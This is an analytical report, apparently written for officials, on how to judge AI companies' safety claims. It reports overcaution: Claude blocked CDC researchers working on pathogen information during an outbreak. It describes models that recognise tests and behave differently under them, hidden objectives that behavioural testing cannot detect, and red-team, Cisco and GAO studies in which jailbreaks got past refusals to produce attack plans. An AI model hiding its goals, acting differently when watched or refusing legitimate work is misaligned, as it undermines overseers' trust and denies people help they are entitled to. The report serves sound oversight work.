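Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the June launch, records that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some of this information bears directly on safety. For example, a model trained without weapons research would have less to reveal when its refusals fail, but outsiders can't confirm that the research was removed without seeing the data. Rivals and attackers would also like to see it. An official usually can't tell whether a company is withholding information to protect the public, to protect its market position or to hide a weak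 result.

Access would be of limited use without people who can interpret what they see, and governments compete for those people with the companies they are checking. Xander Davies, a computer scientist who leads UK AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The Star credits his team with breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Few governments have such a team, and testing Fable 5 stretched even this one. The team told Anthropic that its results were interim, came from a shortened testing period and had required substantial changes to its methods.

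Most testing happens inside the companies. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. GAO notes that developers have more incentive to improve performance than to secure their models against misuse, which gives officials a reason to want a second opinion even when they trust the company.

### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave better during a test because it has recognised the test. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, came across a prescription queued for automatic dispensing at ten times the normal dose. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be.

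Models do not always write down that they suspect a test, so besides reading what the model wrote, Anthropic examined its internal activity and asked it afterwards how likely it had thought a test was. All three methods detected high rates of awareness, but often in different conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly found that six measures of awareness in open models were barely correlated. A developer's claim that a model "rarely notices tests" may therefore be true or false depending on the measure.

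It is harder to establish how much this awareness changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling robots. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, tests would make the model look safer than it is in use. But a blatantly dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and a refusal, and the study found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. In one episode that involved pouring a chemical, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a simulated evaluation, but it still poured the chemical.

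Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing group, in which training against deceptive behaviour reduced covert actions but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may have come from models noticing that they were being tested. The paper concludes that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model's behaviour depends on the test setting, whatever the cause.

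Anthropic remains fairly confident in its own assessment because behaviour generally changed little when its researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, and because earlier models had behaved in public use much as the tests predicted. These are good reasons, but an outsider without access to the model's internals and usage data has to take them on trust. For misuse safeguards, the risk that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test mostly affects trained refusals. Evidence about the main model's suspicions is of little use in judging how a classifier behaves.

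### The case that behavioural testing cannot support what laws ask for

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not slip out of human control and lacks catastrophic capabilities. Behavioural testing means giving a model inputs and observing what it does. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so evaluators cannot use the record to tell the two apart.

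Researchers call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not justify inferring the company's claim from what testers observed. A fragile claim may still be true. To measure the problem, they reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, comparing the access to a model that each one's evidence assumes with the access independent testers normally get. Each of the seven they examined most closely had a mismatch for at least one kind of claim.

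The logic is sound. Each additional hour of the bug bounty without a find lowered the ceiling, but passing a test provides no evidence of safety if a model with a hidden objective would pass just as a harmless model would. If an official puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before such tests, she should still put it at 10% after the model passes a thousand of them.

That result depends on perfect concealment. If a model with a hidden objective revealed it in just 1% of tests, independently each time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without revealing it. Passing all 300 would then lower the official's estimate from 10% to about 0.5%. Current models often write that they suspect they are being tested, so their concealment is not perfect. The argument may grow stronger as models improve, but it doesn't currently show that behavioural tests are useless for detecting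 hidden objectives.

A weaker part of the paper is its account of what the laws require. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, explicitly requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and disclose incidents. They infer that such reports make sense only if a developer can establish that dangerous properties are absent. But a legislator could reasonably have wanted the reports for another reason, such as having a statement on record to hold the company to. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of the 21 instruments the paper covers deliberately call for a documented process because proof is unattainable, and that they checked only four against the original legal text.

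The argument also applies to fewer safeguard claims than the paper's title suggests. Whether a classifier blocks requests for malware is a question about outputs, and the paper accepts behavioural evidence as sufficient for limits on bias and robustness, and for showing that a capability is present. Most assurances about misuse safeguards are closer to these than to claims about hidden motives. Officials should therefore give the paper's warning more weight when a company says that a model has no dangerous tendencies than when it says that a filter stops a certain kind of request.

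For claims that are harder to verify, Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine a model's internals as well as its behavior. In one experiment they cite, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent testers rarely get the access this requires. Internal evidence could also prove as fragile as behavioral evidence, which Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal. Anthropic's three measures of whether a model knows it is being tested disagreed, even though two of them read the model's internals, which suggests that the objection is serious. Seth and Sankarapu respond that several independent kinds of internal evidence should have to agree, and that laws should require narrower claims if this can't be made to work.

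They also consider the rival approach of designing the surrounding controls to limit damage whatever the model is like inside. They reply that this answers a different question from the one in the laws. For misuse, the question about controls is often more useful, because an official worried about crime needs to know what criminals can get out of the whole product.

### What testing can still establish

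The effort needed to break a safeguard is much more informative than whether attackers eventually succeed, since UK AISI has broken every system it has tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of the institute's red team, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UKTN (2025) reported the same trend from the institute's published findings as a roughly 40-fold increase. Davies also found that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were barely more resistant than less capable ones, which suggests that the gains came from deliberate work on safeguards.

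A safeguard that takes seven hours to break will not stop a determined group, but it will discourage many casual users and give more time to detect the rest through monitoring. An official can also use such figures to identify a company whose safeguards fail in minutes while its competitors' last for hours, even though nobody can prove that any of them is secure.

Comparisons are most convincing when the attacker stays the same. Anthropic built an automated attacker and had it attempt the same short hacking tasks with several of its models. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Because Anthropic chose the tasks and built the attacker, the 5% may not hold for other tasks or attackers. But such a large drop under the same attack is good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones.

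Testing before release can also improve a safeguard. CAISI and UK AISI each tested several successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out, and Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen them.

Developers can help by making claims that a test could refute. Anthropic wrote that it expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI's team got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably extract a complete one. The institute cautioned against using these times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it was still adapting its methods. Whether the classifiers met Anthropic's expectation depends on whether partial help counts as a failure,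 so officials should get a company to define failure before testing starts.

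## Demonstrations for legislators and tests by outside groups

Few legislators will read a system card, but dozens of congressional offices have watched an AI model answer a question about mass murder. What they can learn from these demonstrations depends on which model they saw and how someone had prepared it.

### The demonstrations on Capitol Hill

NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee held the April session behind closed doors. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a repost of Politico's report, describes the session as open to all House members, but NCITE later described the audience as the 33-member committee. Neither account gives the number of attendees. The committee called the session bipartisan, though every member named in the two accounts is a Republican.

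NCITE's researchers and students stood beside laptops and helped members type their own questions. The models came from American and foreign developers, and the organisers concealed their names. NCITE distinguishes abliterated models from "uncensored" ones, which are only less likely to refuse.

Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and in under three seconds got an answer that included where to look for the victim. Gabe Evans of Colorado said that models without safeguards had answered every such question, including one about making a nuclear bomb. The side-by-side comparison of an intact and an altered model came from research that NCITE gave reporters at the session.

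Afterwards, Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, said that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", and the session supported this. August Pfluger of Texas found it "really scary" because AI is supposed to have guardrails against questions about attacking a school. His complaint is fair for altered models, but a listener could easily have taken it to mean that ChatGPT or Claude had failed. The only unaltered model whose behaviour the accounts describe had refused.

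The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September, this time to show the models to all of Congress. NCITE (2026) set up seven laptop stations on subjects such as propaganda, choosing targets and radicalising users. It told visitors that there were no abliterated models in 2023 and that there were now more than 5,000, all free to download. Don Bacon, whose Nebraska district includes the centre, had not known about them. A legislator who is unaware of these models learns something important from such a session, even without statistics.

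One congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from the model, asked whether to carry it out, and got the reply "Yes, you should." Samuel Hunter, who co-leads the NCITE project, finds this kind of encouragement more worrying than the information itself, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). One exchange is weak evidence for his view, though he may be right, because a model altered to comply might agree with almost anything. A simple control would have been to ask the model several times, in separate conversations, whether to call off the attack.

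Pedro Allende, the Homeland Security under secretary for science and technology, told NCITE that typing a question and seeing the answer was "irreplaceable" for a member of Congress. His department funds NCITE, so he has some interest in saying so, but his point is plausible because a legislator who types the question herself knows that nobody staged the answer.

The sessions showed that altered models are easy to get and will comply with harmful requests, but they did not test any company's hosted safeguards, as GAO's covert test did. None of the accounts of the House sessions mentions an expert checking whether the answers were right. A reply in three seconds shows that the model complied, but a fluent answer about a nuclear bomb may be wrong or may leave out the hardest part, which is getting the material.

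If altered models are the problem, Congress would have to look at how developers release model files and at the sites that host altered copies. Stricter rules for ChatGPT's filters would not affect a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### CivAI's private demonstrations

CivAI, a non-profit founded in 2023, has given officials demonstrations that come closer to testing companies' own models. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, a newsletter from January 2026, reports that the group had given about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to civil society and government, on subjects from elder fraud to biological risks. Pluribus News reports that its audiences have included staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology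 and a multistate working group of legislators.

Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, showed TIME's reporter an app that got Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. A user could get further explanation of any step with one click. CivAI does not offer the app to the public.

The reporter acknowledged not being a biologist. Siddharth Hiregowdara, another co-founder, told TIME that independent experts in biology and virology, whom the magazine does not name, had found the steps "by and large correct". Google replied that it could not verify research it had been unable to review, and that a specialist in such weapons should assess both the prompts and the responses. Anthropic had run trials in which independent experts judged how much its models could help a novice create dangerous pathogens, and by its measure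 Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the threshold for danger.

CivAI and Anthropic could both be right, because instructions can be accurate and still be of little use to somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. Hiregowdara disputes this, saying that the models also supply the kind of practical tips people usually learn through laboratory work. Government biologists whom neither side had chosen could settle the question if they were given the full transcripts in confidence.

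TIME also reports Hiregowdara's account of a meeting between CivAI and senior staff at a congressional office that deals with national security or intelligence. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had told the staff that its guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour. Hiregowdara said the staff were "shocked" by what CivAI showed them.

The story is plausible, but Hiregowdara is its only source, and TIME names neither the office nor the company. It is also unclear whether the staff saw that company's model. Even if they did, the lobbyists may have been talking about their newest models. TIME notes that companies had tightened the safeguards on their newer models, but the app its reporter saw used older ones. A promise about "our models" can mislead without being false if customers can still use an older version with weaker protection. The staff could have asked which versions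 were still on sale and whether the guardrails covered all of them.

### Ten chatbots and a fictional teenager

Published tests give officials results they can count. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested ten chatbots using 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland. The scenarios covered school attacks, political assassinations, the killing of a healthcare executive, and politically or religiously motivated bombings.

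Each scenario had four questions. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that two suggested the user might be considering violence and the other two asked for practical help. The researchers ran every combination twice and collected 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot, which is consistent with scoring two answers per conversation.

Across all ten products, about 75% of the answers gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of cases and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, a reprint of the Guardian's report. Claude did best, refusing in 49 of 72 cases (68%) and discouraging the user in 76%, so some of its answers must have discouraged the user without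 refusing.

With 72 answers per product, the study can tell the highest and lowest scorers apart, but not the products in between. If the answers were independent, ChatGPT's 61% would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because answers from the same conversation are likely to be similar. A legislator can safely conclude that Claude did better than Perplexity on these scenarios, but a five-point gap between two other products is weak evidence that one did better.

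In reply, Google said the tests had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and some of the answers had been appropriate. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Meta said it had fixed the issue and was working to make its AI better at recognising intent "even when the prompts themselves appear benign". Hart reports in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* that Microsoft also pointed to new safety features, while Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, pointed to its disclaimers.

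Google's reply applies to almost any published test, since companies now replace models faster than outsiders can write up results. That is a reason to repeat the test rather than ignore it. A company that thinks its new model has solved the problem can run the same 18 scenarios and publish the answers. Good results can also become outdated. CCDH questioned whether Claude would still do as well, because Anthropic had weakened a long-standing safety pledge after the study ended.

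Meta's remark about benign prompts is a better objection. Many of the final questions were about places and shops, and a chatbot that refused to answer them for anyone would be useless. But the researchers began each conversation with questions that made the user look suspicious, to test whether the chatbot would connect them with the later ones. Claude often did, which shows that a commercial product can make the connection. It is less clear how often real attackers reveal their intentions so plainly, but one who hid them would probably get more help than the study found.

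CCDH, which chose the scenarios, is a campaign group that wants companies to do more. Officials should keep that in mind, but the four-question design is simple enough for critics to repeat with their own scenarios.

### Cisco's repeated attacks on 15 models

The ten-chatbot study used plain questions that were not meant to trick the models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested how 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI respond when an attacker repeatedly tries to trick them. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, a networking and security company.

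Each model received 2,006 single prompts, all of them attempts to get past its refusals. In a separate test, the attacker could adapt to the model's answers over the course of a conversation. This test comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. The success rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
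| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

In conversation, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, but an official who had seen only the single-prompt results would have thought GPT-5.4 almost as resistant. Conley and Chang therefore want developers to publish both rates and a person to review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models would need this review.

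The Amazon model's result is odd, though, because an attacker can always stop after one message, so persistence cannot by itself make a model safer. The reversal suggests that the two tests used attacks of different difficulty or counted them differently, which may also explain some of the increase for the other models. Comparisons between models within one column are therefore more reliable than comparisons between columns.

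The conversation figures also give the success rate per attack, and a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 11.16% chance of success, about 43% of conversations would include at least one success. The true share is probably lower, because successes are likely to cluster in the same conversations. Still, the share of conversations with a success is closer than the per-attack rate to what an official wants to know, which is how often a persistent user eventually succeeds.

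The table's two Grok rows are for the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on halved attacks' success rate in conversation, from 88.30% to 43.47%. A company could truthfully quote either number, and a customer who chose the faster mode might not know it was more vulnerable.

Conley and Chang acknowledge several limits. They tested the models without the content filters and standing instructions of finished products, so the figures mostly describe trained refusals. They deliberately included prompts likely to succeed, and they relied on existing labels for what counted as a success without checking them again. The subject matter ranged from murder to profanity, so a "success" might be a bomb recipe or a rude joke. Cisco sells software that tests AI models for weaknesses and adds guardrails, so it benefits commercially when customers worry about the guardrails built into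 models.

News coverage of the findings omitted some of these limits. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's team got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Its headline adds that success rates "hit 88%", but that is the rate for Grok across every kind of content in the general test. A legislator who read the headline would have taken 88% as the rate for biological weapons, which nobody had measured.

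### Retesting Grok after an announced fix

When a company says it has fixed a fault, outsiders can check by trying to reproduce it. Early in 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women, and of some children, without their consent. On 14 January, after a worldwide backlash, Elon Musk's social media company X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

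Officials generally applauded the announcement, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. But LBC reported that Guardian journalists had uploaded pictures of clothed women to Grok's image tool and asked it to put them in bikinis. The tool went further, producing short videos of the women undressing.

Reuters then ran a larger retest, described in *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts to find out when it would still make such images. Grok's public account on X no longer produced them in the same volume, but the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned that the people in the photographs had not consented, were vulnerable or would be humiliated. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t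 consent* adds that in some cases the reporters had told it that the subjects were abuse victims. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

X had fixed part of the problem. One of its announced changes blocked sexualised images in public posts, which is where Reuters found an improvement. Another applied only in places "where such content is illegal", and X did not specify which places, so a tester in one country could not tell whether the restriction applied to users in another. An official who hears that a company has "restricted" something should ask which products and countries the restriction covers and have someone test those it doesn't cover.

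Without the warnings about consent, xAI could have argued that its system had no way to detect that the subjects objected, much as Meta had argued that harmful prompts can look benign.

### What makes a demonstration good evidence

These demonstrations and tests differ a good deal in how much an official can learn from them about a company's assurance.

| Demonstration or test | Product named | Set-up | Repetition | Check on the answers |
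|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sessions | No | Models with refusals weakened or removed | Visitors' own questions | None reported |
| CivAI's app | Yes, to TIME | App built to get past safeguards | Not reported | Unnamed experts, according to CivAI |
| Ten-chatbot study | Yes | Accounts posing as 13-year-olds | Each scenario twice | Researchers' own scoring |
| Cisco's 15 models | Yes | Models without product filters | Thousands of attacks per model group | Existing labels |
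| Grok retest | Yes | Public account and chatbot | Nine reporters, series of prompts | Reporters viewed the images |

An official should be able to find out exactly which product and version were demonstrated. Otherwise the company cannot reply and nobody can repeat the test. If naming the product publicly might point attackers to a weakness, the demonstrator can name it in confidence to the committee and the developer.

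Demonstrations and outside tests should use the settings that ordinary customers get, unless they are meant to show what happens without those settings. Grok's reasoning mode shows how much the choice of settings can matter. Testing the weakest setting may be fair, because a criminal would pick it too, but only if the public can choose it.

Repeated runs matter because chatbots' answers are partly random, as PBS noted in its report on an earlier CCDH test. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain request 90% of the time. Someone who tries it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.9^10), and could then show a committee only that one. This would prove that the safeguard can fail, but the committee could easily think that it fails every time. A company can mislead in the opposite direction by showing a single refusal. In either case, the committee could judge the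 safeguard better if it knew how many attempts there were and what happened in all of them.

A demonstration needs an expert when the audience can't judge the harm for itself. Anyone can see that an image undresses a woman, but almost nobody on a congressional staff can tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work. A model that invents a convincing but false recipe may frighten the audience more than one that gives a dull, correct fragment. The expert should work for neither the demonstrator nor the developer and should see the model's complete answer.

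A comparison with a search engine is the hardest of these checks, and none of the accounts of these five tests mentions one. Companies can respond to nearly every demonstration by saying that people could find the same information with a search engine, as Mark Zuckerberg did in Schumer's forum in 2023. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, answered this argument when he discussed the group's earlier test of ChatGPT with PBS. He said that a chatbot combines information into "a bespoke plan for the individual" and that people see it as a trusted guide. That is a reasonable hypothesis about why a chatbot might be worse, but it needs its own evidence. Researchers could give one group of volunteers a chatbot and another only a search engine, give both groups the same task and the same number of hours, and have experts score the results without knowing which group produced them. For dangerous subjects, they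 would have to use a harmless task that needs similar skills.

Comparing a model's output with what a search engine returns is not always relevant. A search engine does not make a fake image of a particular woman or tell a user to go ahead with an attack, so for those harms the model's output is evidence on its own.

Officials should also ask whether the tester tried any legitimate requests, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score in all five tests. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. If legislators judge companies only by how rarely their models help an attacker, they will push those companies towards blocking more legitimate work, and demonstrations of harmful answers will not reveal these failures.

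## The US congressional watchdog's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 GAO, Congress's audit body, tested four companies' hosted products more realistically than most of the demonstrations had. Its investigators used ordinary accounts, did not warn the companies, and asked experts whether the answers would work. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each refused at first, then gave information that GAO judged good enough to plan an attack. But GAO ran only one test per product and did not publish which product gave which answers.

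### How GAO set up the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the work as ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. She could not call a hearing herself, but GAO assigned a team of investigators at her request and made its report public. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO finished the report on 16 October and released it on 18 November.

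For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO selected the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, rather than looking for a weak product. After discussions with experts, it chose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the four A to D. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving a platform the scenario they expected it to handle worst. But no platform faced both scenarios, so nobody can tell whether a difference in results between the scenarios came from the platforms or from the subject matter.

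*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure outside GAO's own report. The investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on the free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions, which almost anyone could have bought, to get higher usage limits.

GAO's investigators wrote their first prompts in advance, drawing on published work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, and academics. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then adapted their requests to each system's answers and got through on all four. If GAO had stopped at the prepared prompts, it would have reported that every product's safeguards had held. In Conley and Chang's tests for Cisco, most models also resisted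 single prompts better than attacks in conversation. An official who hears that a product passed a standard set of prompts should ask whether the testers also tried adapting their prompts to its answers.

GAO also decided in advance to end each test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had not. Without a time limit, a tester could continue for months and eventually report that almost any product had failed. But because the investigators stopped at the first potentially feasible result, they did not measure how much more information a product would have produced or how often it would have failed again.

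### What the investigators obtained

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it did not publish. They obtained the information from each platform in less than 12 hours, under half the time allowed. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The time also included drawing out the details of a plan, so it is not comparable with UK AISI's figures for how long its experts need to break a safeguard.

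Some safeguards acted too late. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended, Brinsa reports, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. This is a drawback of covert testing, since only the companies' internal records would show why the deletions happened.

A late suspension can still be useful because an attack takes time to prepare, and a company that spotted such a conversation a day later could warn the police. GAO's test ended once the testers had the information, so it could not show how often a warning would come in time. None of the published accounts mentions a company alerting the authorities.

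GAO then checked the information, which few outside testers do. It consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department and a specialist from an association of electric companies. Investigators found and photographed materials suggested in the platforms' responses, checked whether a seller would have to report the purchase, and visited suggested locations, but they did not build a device or carry out an attack.

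The checks found that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view, according to Mascaro. GAO still judged all four sets of information viable, meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out" a plan based on them. That is a lower bar than a successful attack, which traffic, weather or the police could still prevent.

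Accounts of the test differed on whether to say that the safeguards had failed. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, contrasts the wording of GAO's report with remarks by Kevin Walsh, the agency's director of IT and cybersecurity audits. The report said that the safeguards triggered and that investigators circumvented them, while Walsh said more bluntly that they "failed". Both descriptions are accurate, because the safeguards detected dangerous requests on every platform but did not keep the information from the people asking for it. A company that tells a committee its safeguards "activated" during a test therefore leaves out the more important part of the result.

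### What the companies replied

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their written comments in the report. Anthropic's letter takes up about six pages, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes Grok.

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can deceive an AI system into producing harmful content, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously". GAO's *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024) had already reported that developers acknowledged their models may be susceptible to attacks despite continuous monitoring. But Anthropic added that it could not verify GAO's findings, Mascaro reports.

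That objection matters because a company cannot confirm or fix a fault without knowing which conversation it appeared in. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO removed specific results and model information from its public report but shared its findings with the companies on request. The news accounts do not explain why Anthropic still could not verify them, when OpenAI could review individual ChatGPT responses. GAO could settle the matter by confidentially giving each company the transcripts from the test of its own product, which would carry little risk because the conversations took place on the company's servers.

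Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that "we continue to improve our models". It had made a similar point about the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of ten chatbots. Google is right that the results are old, since about seven months passed between April and the report's release. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has a much larger safety margin, in June, so GAO most likely tested an earlier Claude.

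OpenAI said it welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to "the work that remains". SpaceXAI said only that it "continues to work diligently" to improve safety with each release.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, according to ABC News. That may well be true, but GAO tested each platform only once, in the spring, so it has not checked the changes. Rerunning the old prompts on the new versions would not be enough, because the testers had adapted the successful prompts to the earlier versions' answers. A new version could block all of those prompts and still be vulnerable to a tester who adapted to its answers. A fair retest would need investigators to start afresh with the same scenario and time limit.

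The replies did not change GAO's overall judgement, which it based on what its investigators had already obtained rather than on the companies' promises of improvement. The agency accepted that providers would continue to refine their safeguards, but it called the technology's misuse "a growing risk to national and economic security". Walsh told ABC News and other reporters that the companies had assured GAO they were concerned about the problem and researching it, but he said the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

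### Three poor answers in 325

OpenAI also reported that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy expectations, according to Brinsa's account of the company's letter. A committee could therefore hear from OpenAI that more than 99% of the answers met its standard and from GAO that ChatGPT had produced viable information for an attack, and both statements would be true.

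Part of the explanation is that a long conversation gives a safeguard many chances to fail. If each answer independently has a 3 in 325 chance of falling short, the chance of at least one failure is about 9% over ten answers and about 60% over 100 answers, or 1 − (1 − 3/325)^100. A failure here means an answer below OpenAI's standard, which could be a minor lapse and might not contain anything an attacker could use.

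Three failures are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.2% to 2.7%. Across that range, the chance of at least one failure in 100 answers runs from about 17% to 93%.

In practice the answers are not independent, because the user chooses each request after reading the previous answer. After a refusal, the user can change the request, and after a partial success, the user can build on it. The model's earlier answers also stay in the conversation and influence the later ones. Depending on how the three failures arose, the same count of 3 in 325 could mean very different things for the next 100 answers:

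| How the three failures arose (hypothetical) | Chance of at least one failure in the next 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Independently, at a constant rate | About 60% |
| From a single slip that spoiled three answers in a row | About 27% |
| All in the last 60 answers, after the user had learned what worked | About 99% |

The second row treats the three failures as one event in 325 answers. The third row uses a rate of 3 in 60, or 5%, and assumes that the user continues in the same way. This third case is the closest to what a determined attacker does, but the average over all 325 answers doesn't show it. To tell these cases apart, an official would need to know where in the conversations the failures occurred, which OpenAI could disclose without revealing what anyone typed.

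OpenAI's count may also differ from GAO's finding because OpenAI compared individual answers with its own policy, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole would help someone carry out an attack. If the three poor answers contained the crucial information, OpenAI and GAO agree about what went wrong, and the company needs to stop a small number of serious failures.

Much of the viable information may instead have come from the 322 answers that met OpenAI's standard. Each could be harmless alone and still supply part of a plan. Lowering the failure rate would not solve that problem, because these answers already comply with the policy. OpenAI would have to judge whole conversations, and perhaps change the policy too. GAO and OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by marking the answers that the viable information depended on and comparing them with the three that OpenAI rejected.

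The published accounts do not mention anyone outside OpenAI checking its count. OpenAI applied its current policy, which may differ from the one in force during the spring test. An outside reviewer could score the same 325 responses without seeing OpenAI's marks, and the number of disagreements would show how much the result depends on who scores them.

### How far the results can be generalised

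The Stochastic Parrot quotes Walsh calling the work "our single test of each of these companies" and notes GAO's caution that the sample was not statistically significant. Four successes in four tests are still informative. Suppose testers like GAO's have the same chance, p, of getting through on each product within 24 working hours. The chance of four successes is then p^4, which is below 5% unless p is at least 47%. If such testers failed three times in four, GAO would have had about a 0.4% chance of succeeding on all four.

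GAO's result is good evidence against a claim that popular chatbots reliably stop a persistent user, but it gives only a poor estimate of how often any particular chatbot fails, because GAO tested each one only once. Even a product that testers could beat only 5% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing its single test. The four products may also differ in strength, and one test of each cannot show by how much.

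Legislators cannot use the report to rank the companies either, because GAO did not disclose which letter stood for which company. This protects the public, since the full results could have directed an attacker to the product that gave the most useful answers. It also protects the companies, because SpaceXAI, which gave the shortest reply, and OpenAI, which supplied a figure, share the blame equally in the public version, whatever their products did. A committee could reasonably ask in a closed session which company each letter represents.

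The age of the tested versions also limits the conclusion. GAO wrote in October about the technology "in its current state", but its direct evidence came from the spring. The wording is defensible as a judgement about the technology in general, since neither GAO nor the companies claimed that anyone had since solved the problem. But the test is not enough to support it as a statement about the products on sale in November.

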